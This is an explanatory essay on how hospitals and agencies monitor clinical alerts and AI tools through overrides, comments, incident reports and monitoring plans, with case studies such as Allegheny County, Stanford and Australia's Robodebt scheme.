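Nurses who wrote that the patient looked well seem to have had information the model lacked, and the developer could look for a way to add it. Where treatment had already begun, the alert was often right but staff learned nothing new from it, so the remedy is to silence it once treatment starts. Patients whose alerts were closed within three seconds had sepsis at exactly the rate the model predicted, so those overrides contain no information about the patients. Staff probably closed these alerts because of workload and habit.

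A developer who labelled all 1,000 alerts as false alarms would train the model to classify 112 patients with sepsis as healthy. The 3% may be too low because unequal testing could distort the grouped figures, as in the nurse's monthly report.

### The scoring error in Allegheny County

A software fault in child protection shows that overrides can contain unnoticed information about a failing system. Allegheny County discovered that some database queries behind its risk score had wrongly returned zeros, so call screeners had seen the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that screeners saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with scores recalculated afterwards.

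Supervisors can override the software when it marks a referral as a mandatory investigation. Staff investigated 66% of the marked referrals, but only 57% of these when the recalculated score wouldn't have marked them. They also caught scores that were too low. Among referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest.

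The investigations mostly supported these decisions. In the same band, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. Caseworkers don't see the score, so this check is fairly independent. But it covers only families staff chose to investigate, and opening a case is another agency decision, so it doesn't show which children were in danger.

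"Wrong" here means different from the recalculated score, which is also only a prediction. Some recalculated scores may also reflect changes made to a family's file after the call, such as the agency identifying a different adult as the suspected abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had much less effect than the faulty queries. Staff were also less successful at correcting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

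The screeners could compensate because they still had the county's full records, where the missing information was correct, and because they had learned the job before the score existed. They seem not to have recognised the fault itself. The tool showed them only the score, and the researchers suggest that they might have found the fault if they had also seen the inputs. A screener who saw "previous referrals: 0" for a family she had dealt with three times could report a specific error. If she only noticed that the score was surprisingly low, she would probably use her own judgement and not report it.

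Workers in the county later described pressure not to override high scores. This pressure makes the log less informative, because overrides that screeners are afraid to make never appear in it.

### Finding broken alerts in angry comments

Typed comments can reveal faults that a menu of reasons would hide. Researchers at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, collected 68 cases of malfunctioning alerts from American health care organisations. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reports that organisations most commonly discovered the faults through user complaints, made to the help desk or by similar routes. A student researcher at Partners found five of the cases by chance while reading the reasons clinicians had typed when overriding alerts.

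Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then deliberately searched override comments for signs of broken alert rules. They examined every rule in their database that had at least ten override comments and classified each by hand. Broken rules were much more common than they expected. The number of comments didn't predict whether a rule was broken, which makes sense because clinicians often use the comment box for notes about the patient, so a useful alert can attract many comments. Strongly negative comments, however, tended to accompany faulty rules. The researchers recommend reading all override comments regularly, and suggest that a hospital with few staff could use a list of angry words to choose which to read.

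These faults mostly annoy people. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for hospital admissions that also appears when an outpatient clinician opens the patient's record. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, trace such faults to changes in medical codes, software upgrades, and the transfer of alerts from one computing environment to another. But a search for angry comments won't find an alert that has stopped firing.

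### Feedback links at two hospital groups

Comments in an override box reach the developer only if someone looks for them. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* describes a more direct route at Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The paper gives the study period as 30 months, although its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41.

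Each alert displayed a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking on one opened a window for a comment, and the software recorded which alert and patient it concerned so the user didn't have to. The comment went by email to the team that maintained the alerts. Team members checked the patient's chart, tested the alert's logic, contacted the user if necessary, and tried to reply with what they had found. They also received a daily email of the previous day's override comments.

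The two groups received 2,639 comments through the links, or about one for every 18,000 times an alert fired. They also received 623,270 override comments. The link comments were more useful, because people who click on a feedback link usually want something changed. Face ratings without a comment didn't help, because the team couldn't tell what the user disliked.

The paper describes four changes that followed:

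- Someone accidentally released a test version of an alert about a rare drug interaction, and it fired for every adult patient. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team corrected the alert within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. The help desk's report of the same fault arrived much later.
- An alert warned that heart surgery patients hadn't received a beta blocker, although one of them had. The alert's list of beta blockers left out carvedilol. Adding it cut the number of alerts by 97%.
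- Clinicians complained that sepsis alerts fired for patients without sepsis. The team decided that the main fault was a lack of explanation, and added the risk factors and test results behind each alert. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians seemed to find them better.
- A small hospital had no use for an alert about assigning patients to a team, because it didn't assign them to teams. The group switched the alert off there.

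The Boston team spends about an hour each working day reading override comments and another half hour checking charts. It receives roughly 450 comments per working day, which leaves about eight seconds for each.

The study covered only rule-based alerts because neither hospital group had yet built an equivalent feedback system for predictive models. A single comment can't prove that a predicted risk of 9% is wrong, although one was enough to prove that carvedilol was missing from the list. A comment about a model's inputs, such as "this blood test is from before the transfusion", is more useful because the developer can check it.

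A comment box can also be dangerous if staff use it to leave messages for colleagues who can't see them. Some clinicians answered an alert about metal implants and MRI scans by typing "please discuss with patient", but the MRI staff never saw the message. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found the same problem with drug warnings. Some prescribers wrote notes leaving the matter to a colleague, who often couldn't read them. The box should show who will read the comment and when.

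### Ratings of a language model in a Belgian hospital

Developers of large language models face a different problem, because the same model can answer thousands of different questions. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels that uses patients' records to answer clinicians' questions about them. The design lets clinicians score each answer from 1 to 10, choose a reason such as "hallucination" or "omission", and add a comment. The project team sorts reports as they arrive, prioritizes serious ones, and reviews them all at a monthly meeting. The published results show only thumbs up or down, so the team may have added the 1-to-10 scale later or simplified it.

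During a one-month pilot, 28 doctors rated 47 of 815 answers. The hospital then offered the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it between May and October 2025. The table compares their ratings with those at the two American hospital groups.

| | Alerts or answers shown | Ratings | Share rated | Negative ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham, alerts | 21.3 million | 6,028 | 0.03% | 59% |
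| Vanderbilt, alerts | 26.1 million | 767 | 0.003% | 80% |
| Brussels, pilot | 815 | 47 | 5.8% | 47% |
| Brussels, routine use | about 20,000 | 190 | under 1% | 53% |

Doctors rated a larger share of the assistant's answers than of the alerts, probably in part because they chose to ask the assistant a question, while alerts interrupt them. Griot and colleagues attribute the fall after the pilot to the enthusiasm of the pilot's volunteers, who also knew that researchers were watching.

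Individual comments from the pilot were useful. One doctor noticed that the assistant could read imaging reports but not pathology reports, and the team traced an omission to pathology results that the software hadn't indexed correctly. The ratings alone were less reliable. One doctor gave a thumbs up to an answer and then wrote that it had described an eye operation wrongly. Another reported a hallucination because the assistant said the clinical team was considering palliative care, which wasn't in the notes, but the doctor added that the statement was true.

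### Who stays silent

Users who comment aren't representative of all users. At Mass General Brigham, 1,128 people wrote through the feedback links, while 35,832 left override comments. Griot and colleagues suggest that most clinicians are too busy to rate an answer unless it is strikingly good or bad, and that some give up with each extra click. In the Brussels pilot, 13 of the 18 ratings with comments were negative.

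Staff also can't report an error they haven't noticed. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a research centre at the MedStar Health hospital group, describes a simulation in which doctors replied to patients using AI-written drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it.

When staff give little feedback, the error rate therefore remains almost unknown. The Brussels hospital received 100 negative ratings for about 20,000 answers. If clinicians noticed and reported every error, 0.5% of answers were wrong. But the hospital would also have received 100 negative ratings if 5% of answers were wrong and clinicians noticed a quarter of those errors and reported two in five of the ones they noticed. Griot and colleagues conclude that voluntary ratings aren't enough and suggest that hospitals also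 review a sample of conversations. A random sample would include answers that no clinician had questioned.

Getting a reply probably makes staff more likely to keep reporting problems. The team in Boston and Nashville found that users were often grateful for an answer, and that some then mentioned other problems with the software. Neither study compared people who got a reply with people who didn't, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, a nurse who reports the same fault twice and hears nothing has little reason to report it again. The developer will then see fewer complaints and may conclude that the fault is gone.

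### Why incident reports seldom mention AI

The third channel is for events that harmed a patient or could have. A nurse describes the event in a form, and a manager or safety officer reviews it. If the reviewer suspects the software contributed, they can pass the report to its developer. Some reports also go to a state agency or a regulator.

One report can reveal a fault that affects a whole hospital. At 10 p.m. one Sunday, a nurse in Pennsylvania reported that her pager wasn't receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. She tested her colleagues' pagers, and none worked. No other ward had complained because none had noticed the alarms had stopped. The engineers restarted the system, and it was working again by 12:30 a.m.

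That case comes from a newsletter by Pennsylvania's patient safety agency, which runs the largest database of its kind in the United States. In the same issue, Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) says the agency has found "very few" reports naming AI as a cause, but gives no count. For scale, hospitals and other facilities in the state filed 326,672 reports in 2025 (Patient Safety Authority, 2026). In most of the AI cases the agency examined, the software had helped, for example by finding something on a scan that a radiologist had missed. In one of the few harmful cases, a new AI program produced so many notifications that staff were late to find an urgent one.

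The low number is weak evidence of safety, because AI's part in an event is easy to miss. Staff may not know that a device uses AI, or may not mention it in the report. A clinician who follows bad advice may discover the mistake only months later, when nobody remembers the advice. It is also unclear what counts as an event. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, the agency's head of data asks whether a clinician who rightly ignores a poor recommendation should report it. Developers would benefit from hearing about it, because the same recommendation could mislead another doctor, but many may regard ignoring it as a normal part of working with AI.

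Incident reports miss most events even when no AI is involved. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that over 95% of the harmful events in medical records never reach official reports. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* notes that the people who process reports are often ward managers with many other duties, so the events that are reported may wait for attention.

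Regulators' databases have similar gaps. Device classifications lack codes for AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, so researchers have to search for relevant reports by hand. Of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses, according to an analysis cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) in *From model failure to system harm*. These figures don't give a rate of harm, because the reports don't show how often people used the devices.

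Checking cases directly finds many more problems. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%). Of those harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that the investigators linked to the model. Harmful advice is therefore much more common than proven harm, and developers need to know about both.

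### New schemes for AI incidents

Several American organisations have begun to let staff flag AI's involvement in problems through their existing reporting systems. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a box that staff can tick if AI was involved in a safety event. It has also opened an inbox for less serious problems, and clinicians who understand AI help to review the reports. MedStar has a similar option in its reporting system, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because staff may attribute a fault in the AI to something else. Healthcare Innovation, which reported both schemes in March 2026, does not give the number of reports they have received.

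ECRI, the nonprofit that is also tracking AI devices for the FDA, has extended its national problem-reporting network to cover AI errors. Anyone in health care can report confidentially and for free. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers and hospitals about serious hazards. Its announcement gives no number of AI reports either, but it includes a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey is too small and selective to give national rates, but the share who weren't sure is notable because most respondents were responsible for safety.

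Some large organisations have no such channel. In January, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG, 2026) reported that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The service had approved two chat tools for use with patients' information without involving its own patient safety centre. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026), published in June, found 135 prompts that staff had shared on an internal site, 79 of them clinical. Leaders compared the tools to search engines and emphasised the user's own responsibility. That view makes it less likely that anyone will collect the errors, because each one looks like one user's carelessness.

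A tick box still depends on the nurse knowing AI was involved. The reporting software could instead look up which AI tools had shown advice about the patient in the previous day or two, and attach the scores, times and model versions to her report. She would only have to describe what happened. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* recommends documenting when AI informs a diagnosis, which would make this search possible.

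### What aviation can teach

The usual model for reporting without blame is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report unsafe situations, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can punish pilots, pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anybody.

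NASA's analysts read each report and may telephone the sender for details before they remove the names. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents and crimes. When it learns of a violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty if the person sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the person meets certain other conditions. The violation can still go on the person's record. NASA warns the organisations that can correct a hazard, and publishes lessons in a newsletter and a searchable database.

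An independent recipient for reports is the easiest part to copy. ECRI already is one, and Pennsylvania's agency has no regulatory powers. Both are more credible than a vendor, which might lose customers if it publicised faults, or a manager who writes the nurse's appraisal. But ECRI and the agency can't change a model, so they depend on developers to act on the reports they pass on.

Keeping reports both confidential and detailed enough to be useful is harder. A report about a near collision still makes sense without the pilot's name or the flight number, but the developer of a sepsis alert needs the inputs, the score and the model version, which could identify the patient and the nurse. The hospital could keep the names and give the developer a coded case number, as it does with the radiology registry described earlier.

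Immunity is the hardest feature of aviation reporting to transfer to hospitals. The FAA can offer it because the FAA is the body that would impose the penalty. A nurse who reports that she dismissed a correct alert could face discipline from her employer and licensing board, and a lawsuit from the patient's family. American law gives some protection to reports made to certified patient safety organisations, but these organisations can't stop a court from examining the medical record. A hospital can at least promise in writing not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report.

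Publishing reports of some faults would help other hospitals. If one hospital reported that its alert had left out the drug carvedilol, others could check their own alerts, just as pilots can learn from a problem with an aircraft type they fly. A report that a model overestimates risk at one hospital is less useful elsewhere, because patients, thresholds and data differ.

Aviation also has the advantage of fast feedback, which no reporting rule can supply. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude usually finds out within minutes, from the instruments or from a controller. The nurse who doubted an alert on 9 March learned only from her monthly report that the patient had sepsis. A "report a problem" button beside the case in that report would let her report a problem as soon as she learned of it.

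## How organisations turn the information into a change

Suppose a nurse reports that the sepsis alert keeps firing for patients who are only in pain after surgery, and her report reaches the hospital's software team with the case attached. Somebody now has to decide whether to change anything, what to change, and who may change it. Organisations often get stuck at this stage, even when the information is good.

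### Adjusting the alert or questioning it

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished corrections that leave the goals and rules alone (single-loop learning) from corrections that change them (double-loop learning). *What is Double-Loop Learning?* gives the example of a household thermostat that turns on the heating when the room drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which is single-loop learning, whereas asking whether 68 degrees is the right temperature is double-loop learning.

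A hospital whose sepsis alert misses 40 patients a year might lower the alert's threshold from 6% to 4%. The alert will then catch some of the 40 but also raise more false alarms. This is single-loop learning, because everyone involved still assumes that the hospital should be predicting sepsis.

Now suppose doctors review 100 of the false alarms and find that 30 of the patients had another condition that needed a doctor just as urgently, such as internal bleeding or an inflamed pancreas, which the woman with the hip operation had. The hospital could then consider predicting who will need intensive care within a day, whatever the cause, instead of predicting sepsis. A nurse would respond to either alert in much the same way, by checking the patient and calling a doctor. The new target would also have faults, because admission to intensive care depends partly on how many beds are free.

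Hospitals rarely get to that question from monitoring charts, because the charts record the patient with pancreatitis only as a false alarm. Somebody has to read the cases and feel free to criticise the goal. Coastal Cluster's *Double loop learning in organizations*, a summary of a 1977 article by Argyris, adds that older and more successful organisations tend to have buried their deep-seated problems early in their development.

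Allegheny County has a problem of this kind. Its score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and changing the cut-off would not make it a judgement of whether the child is safe now.

### Fixing a problem without telling anyone

Before an organisation can learn in either way, it has to hear about the problem. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses at nine American hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors and 166 were obstacles such as missing supplies, information or equipment. For 93% of the obstacles, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and told nobody who could have stopped the problem from happening again. For example, a night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another ward, including extra sets for her colleagues. Nurses lost an average of 33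 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have removed.

Tucker and Edmondson counted a nurse's response as an attempt at prevention even if the nurse just told someone about the problem, and only 7% of responses qualified. If the same ratio held for software faults, staff would work around about 13 faults for every one they reported. The researchers mostly chose hospitals known for excellent nursing, so ordinary hospitals may do no better.

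Nurses had good reasons to behave this way. They were short of time, their patients came first, and seven of the nine nurses asked about it said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. According to ECRI's *Reporting and Second-Order Problem Solving Can Turn Short-Term Fixes into Long-Term Remedies*, staff who speak up about small failures also risk a reputation as complainers. When one nurse in the study rang another ward about a mistake, she began by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

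The study is small and predates AI alerts, but the habit would carry over easily. A nurse who notices that the sepsis alert is unreliable after surgery can start closing it for surgical patients. That solves her own problem but doesn't help a new colleague who hasn't learned to do the same, and the developer sees only another closed alert. If the developer later fixes the fault for some other reason, the nurse will go on closing alerts that are now correct.

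### What a working process needs

Many hospitals have no fixed procedure for dealing with what they learn. Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* monitored their models ad hoc. An informatics chief at a large academic centre recalled that nobody there used to monitor anything, and that the centre then settled for a yearly check. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals did some post-implementation monitoring in 2024.

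A workable plan fits on one page. This invented example is for a sepsis alert that each year fires 400 times, is right 40% of the time and misses 40 patients with sepsis.

| Part of the plan | Entry for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Owner | The doctor who leads the sepsis team, with a named deputy |
| Limits that require action | Fewer than 60 of the last 200 alerts correct (80 expected); more than 15 missed patients in a quarter (10 expected); no alerts at all for seven days |
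| Review date | First Tuesday of each month, and after every software update |
| Authority to suspend | The owner, or the senior nurse on duty at night; wards then go back to scoring patients by hand |
| Reply to staff who reported a problem | Within five working days, with the decision and the reason |

The owner has to be one person. IHI, an American organisation that works to improve health care, describes hospitals where a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist share responsibility for each model. Together they have the necessary skills, but each can assume that another is dealing with the problem, so one of them should have the duty to act.

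When a figure crosses one of the limits, the committee has to act. Without limits, a committee can watch a figure fall month after month and only agree to keep monitoring it. The limits should suit the volume of cases, like the alarm limits described earlier. At this hospital, a day without a sepsis alert is no sign of a fault, because it happens by chance about one day in three. A gap of seven days would happen by chance only about once in five years, so it probably means that the alert has broken.

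*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends scheduled reviews, with extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts in performance or system updates. But if the committee cancels a scheduled review, the system keeps running. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses for systems whose performance nobody can monitor as they change. Permission to use such a system would expire after a short period unless somebody tested it again, so a missed test would take the system out of use.

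Authority to suspend a system matters most when its owner is unavailable. The hospital group in Boston corrected its runaway drug alert within four hours because the people who read the complaints could also change the alert. A ward that must wait for a committee would keep receiving bad advice for weeks. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes interview questions for an organisation's leaders about who monitors the system and what would cause them to shut it down, which are a good test of whether such authority exists.

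The hospital should send the reply even when it decides to change nothing. A nurse who learns that one in four alerts for her surgical patients is right may start taking them seriously instead of going back to closing them.

### Stanford's monitoring plans

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's framework, which requires specific action when a system doesn't behave as intended. Each monitoring plan sets out the metrics, when to review them, who must act on a change, and what they should do. The metrics cover integrity (whether the system runs without errors), performance (whether its output is accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients).

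One of the systems under this regime uses a language model to recommend which surgical patients should be under the joint care of their surgeons and a hospitalist, a doctor who manages general medical problems in hospital. The model reads the anaesthesia assessment and medication list of each patient due for surgery the next day. Doctors make the decision, and can type a reason when they decline a recommendation. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford monitors this tool and six others.

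| | What the team tracks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Records processed, response times and error codes; whether records pulled again for some test patients still match the originals | Few errors in more than 7,500 runs of the seven tools |
| Performance | Whether doctors agree with the recommendation | 77.9% positive |
| Impact | Share of patients confirmed as suitable whom the hospitalists then see; running costs | 50% seen |

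The team also keeps a set of test cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and adds new cases based on doctors' feedback. Whenever a vendor updates or retires the underlying language model, the team reruns these cases and uses the results to decide how to update the model or whether to replace it.

None of these metrics measures whether patients recover better, since a visit from a hospitalist is only a step towards that. The overall agreement figure also overstates how often doctors accepted the tool's recommendations to refer a patient. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) reports 79% overall agreement, but doctors accepted only 58% of those recommendations. Most of the agreement concerned patients whom the tool did not recommend referring and the doctor did not want to refer.

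The typed reasons and a review of patients' charts were more useful than the percentages. Between September 2025 and February 2026 the tool assessed 6,193 cases, and doctors gave feedback on 1,077. They wanted to refer 19 patients whom the tool had passed over. Wang and colleagues worked out why in each case, and the last column below gives a possible remedy.

| Why the tool and the doctor differed | Patients | Change that would help |
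|---|---|---|
| The written criteria left out a relevant condition | 7 | Extend the criteria |
| The doctor misjudged the patient's eligibility or filled in the form wrongly | 6 | Improve the form and the training |
| A complication arose after the recommendation | 2 | Assess patients again later |
| The anaesthesia notes were incomplete | 2 | Complete the notes earlier, or use other records |
| The model overlooked criteria that were in the notes | 2 | Change the model or its instructions |

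A better language model would have helped two of the 19. A team that saw only the total might have spent months choosing a new model.

The doctors were not always right either. In 76 cases they declined a recommendation because they considered the patient's condition too simple. The researchers reviewed 15 of these patients whom the hospitalists never saw and found that six clearly met the criteria. If Stanford had retrained the tool to agree with its doctors, it would have learned to pass over such patients.

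Wang and colleagues report that the tool found 94% of suitable patients. That figure is probably too high because doctors commented more often on patients the tool had recommended than on those it hadn't, a mild form of the selective labels problem. If the cases with feedback are otherwise typical, the published figures imply a rate of about 86% across all 6,193 cases.

The team kept the tool's instructions fixed during the study, so the paper shows which changes would help but not what happened once they were made. Stanford did change its chat assistant, which answers questions about patients' records, in response to complaints from pilot users. It added records from outside hospitals and let users choose the period to search.

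Another change involved a model that looks for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that mostly affects the legs. Tsering (2025) explains in *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* that a high score leads to a diagnosis only if the patient reports symptoms, the family doctor gets a notification and makes a referral, and a clinic measures the blood flow. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the framework paper, a review found that this process was missing its targets, and changes to the workflow led to more patients being examined. The summary is a weak source and gives no figures, but the account is plausible. It shows the value of tracking impact separately, because an accurate score doesn't help a patient who never reaches the clinic.

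### Finding out late

The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses an algorithm that predicts cancer patients' risk of death and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. Ravi Parikh, who led the 2022 study that reported the decline, said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt conversations that might have spared patients unnecessary chemotherapy.

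The article doesn't specify the measure. If it was the share of dying patients whom the algorithm flagged, doctors received 70 fewer prompts for every 1,000 deaths. They couldn't notice prompts that never appeared, and only a routine technical check found the fault. The study came out about two years after the pandemic began, though the hospital may have known about the fault earlier.

Frequent checks need staff. The same article reports that Stanford spent 115 working hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability. At that rate, auditing each of the 100 or so algorithms at Duke Health once a year would take about 5,800 hours, or roughly three full-time employees. A hospital that reuses its audit tools would probably need fewer hours, because repeating an audit should take less time than setting up the first one. Comparing predicted deaths with recorded ones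 is much simpler than a full audit, and would have been enough to reveal the problem in Pennsylvania.

### Choosing a change that fits the cause

Once a service knows what went wrong, it can choose among changes that vary widely in size. The table lists them from mildest to strongest.

| Change | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Staff misread the score or don't know its limits | Staff leave, and their replacements don't know |
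| Workflow | Good advice reaches the wrong person or comes at a bad time | The work moves to someone with no time for it |
| Threshold | The model ranks patients well but fires too often or too rarely | Fewer false alarms mean more missed patients, and the reverse |
| Recalibration | Predicted risks are consistently too high or too low | The old threshold now selects different patients |
| Retraining | The model ranks patients worse than before or lacks useful information | Distorted outcomes spoil the new version, or its errors fall in new places |
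| Withdrawal | The system does more harm than good, or nobody can support it | Staff have lost the habit of working without it |

Staff often confuse changing the threshold with recalibration. Suppose 15% of the patients given a 10% risk score have sepsis. Their odds are 15 to 85 rather than 10 to 90, about 1.6 times as high. If the model underestimates everyone's odds by the same factor, the developer can recalibrate it by multiplying all the odds by 1.6. A score of 4% becomes 6.2%, and a score of 20% becomes 28%. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But if the hospital keeps its threshold at 6%, patients who used to score 4% now set off the alert. The hospital may want that, since their risk is 6.2%, but it should warn the nurses who will answer the extra alerts.

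The table does not list actions in the order to try them. If a fault is dangerous, the service should suspend the system before looking for the cause. The Digital Medicine Society recommends an escalation plan of pausing the system, then recalibrating it, and finally retiring it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also mentions restriction, which could mean using the model only for patients for whom it still works well.

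*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* advises services to plan how they would safely remove a system if it fails or if the company that supports it goes out of business. For a sepsis alert, the plan would include who checks the patients it used to check, from the night the alert is removed.

### When a more accurate update leads to worse decisions

Retraining can backfire even with perfect data, because staff have learned when the old version makes mistakes. In an invented example, nurses working alone are right 80% of the time with every kind of patient. The old model performs poorly for patients who have had surgery, so the nurses have learned to use their own judgement for those patients and follow the model for the rest.

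| Patients | Old model right | New model right | Nurses right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 without surgery or kidney disease | 665 | 680 | 560 |
| 100 with kidney disease | 95 | 40 | 80 |
| 200 after surgery | 80 | 170 | 160 |
| All 1,000 | 840 | 890 | 800 |

With the old model, the nurses' decisions are right for 665 + 95 + 160 = 920 patients. The new model is more accurate, at 89% compared with 84%, but if the nurses kept their habits, they would be right for only 680 + 40 + 160 = 880 patients. They would follow bad advice about kidney patients, where they had no reason to doubt it, and ignore good advice about surgical patients. Once they learned to do the opposite, they would be right for 680 + 80 + 170 = 930. How long that takes depends on how quickly they hear about outcomes, and judging by earlier sections, they probably won't hear quickly.

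A developer or hospital can test for this before release:

1. Run both versions on the same past cases with known outcomes, and count the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Here there are at least 55, all with kidney disease.
2. Break those cases down by the groups that staff treat differently. A fall from 95 to 40 in a group of 100 is obvious, but the same fall in a group of five could be chance.
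3. Combine the new version's answers with staff's current habits, which the log of overrides reveals. This gives the 880 in the example.
4. Release the new version on randomly chosen wards first, and compare the accuracy of decisions there with the others.

Testing on past cases has the limits described earlier, but it takes few resources. *The EU AI Act*, a guide to compliance for healthcare facilities, describes a hospital that tests each vendor update on its own historical cases before using it. The hospital should compare the two versions case by case. If it had looked only at the overall scores, 89% for the update and 84% for the current version, it would have approved this update.

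If the test finds new errors, the developer can penalise them during training, which trades some overall accuracy for fewer errors where staff rely on the model. In the example, it would be easier to keep the old version for kidney patients. Decisions would then be right for 935 patients straight away, and for 945 once nurses began to trust the advice on surgical patients. At the very least, the hospital should tell nurses which patients the update affects. A release note that said only "improved accuracy" would be true, but it would encourage nurses to trust the advice on kidney patients when they should be more wary of it.

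### Robodebt

In the examples so far, somebody wanted to know whether the system worked. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Department of Human Services repeatedly received that information but continued the scheme for years. The department used it to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare benefits. The scheme involved no machine learning. Software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. It then issued debt notices automatically, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). No frontline worker reviewed the calculation before the letter went out, so the scheme had no overrides to learn from.

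Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but not for a student who earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims a benefit for the other half. Her annual income is $19,500, which averages $750 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. The software calculates that she was overpaid $300 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and bills her $3,900, although she earned nothing in those fortnights and owes nothing.

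Officials had used averaging before. According to BTW Media, the new elements were the scale, the online process, and the expectation that recipients would supply old pay information themselves. Some recipients couldn't answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains, and their debts stood because they didn't reply.

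Lawyers advised as early as 2014 that averaging of this kind would not be lawful. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian regulator APRA. People also appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn the department's decisions. From 2016 the tribunal began to question the legal basis for averaging. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, who had served on the tribunal and its predecessor for decades, gave the first of five decisions explaining why such debts were unlawful. He reasoned that an average was not sufficient evidence of what someone had earned in a given fortnight, and that recipients had no duty to disprove the debt by producing payslips, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

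The department lost these cases, so it had the rulings. At least 424 tribunal cases went against averaging, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, an interview with a minister from the government that set up the later inquiry. The minister was a political opponent of the governments that ran the scheme, but he attributes the figure to the inquiry.

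The inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined why none of the government's lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman or the information commissioner had stopped the scheme. One reason was that the department treated each defeat as a matter between itself and one person. The Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging (quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*). An appeal to the tribunal's upper level would have made the cases public. The department never appealed, although Carney said it usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake. The Commission found that not appealing shielded the Department of Social Services, the other department involved, from bad publicity.

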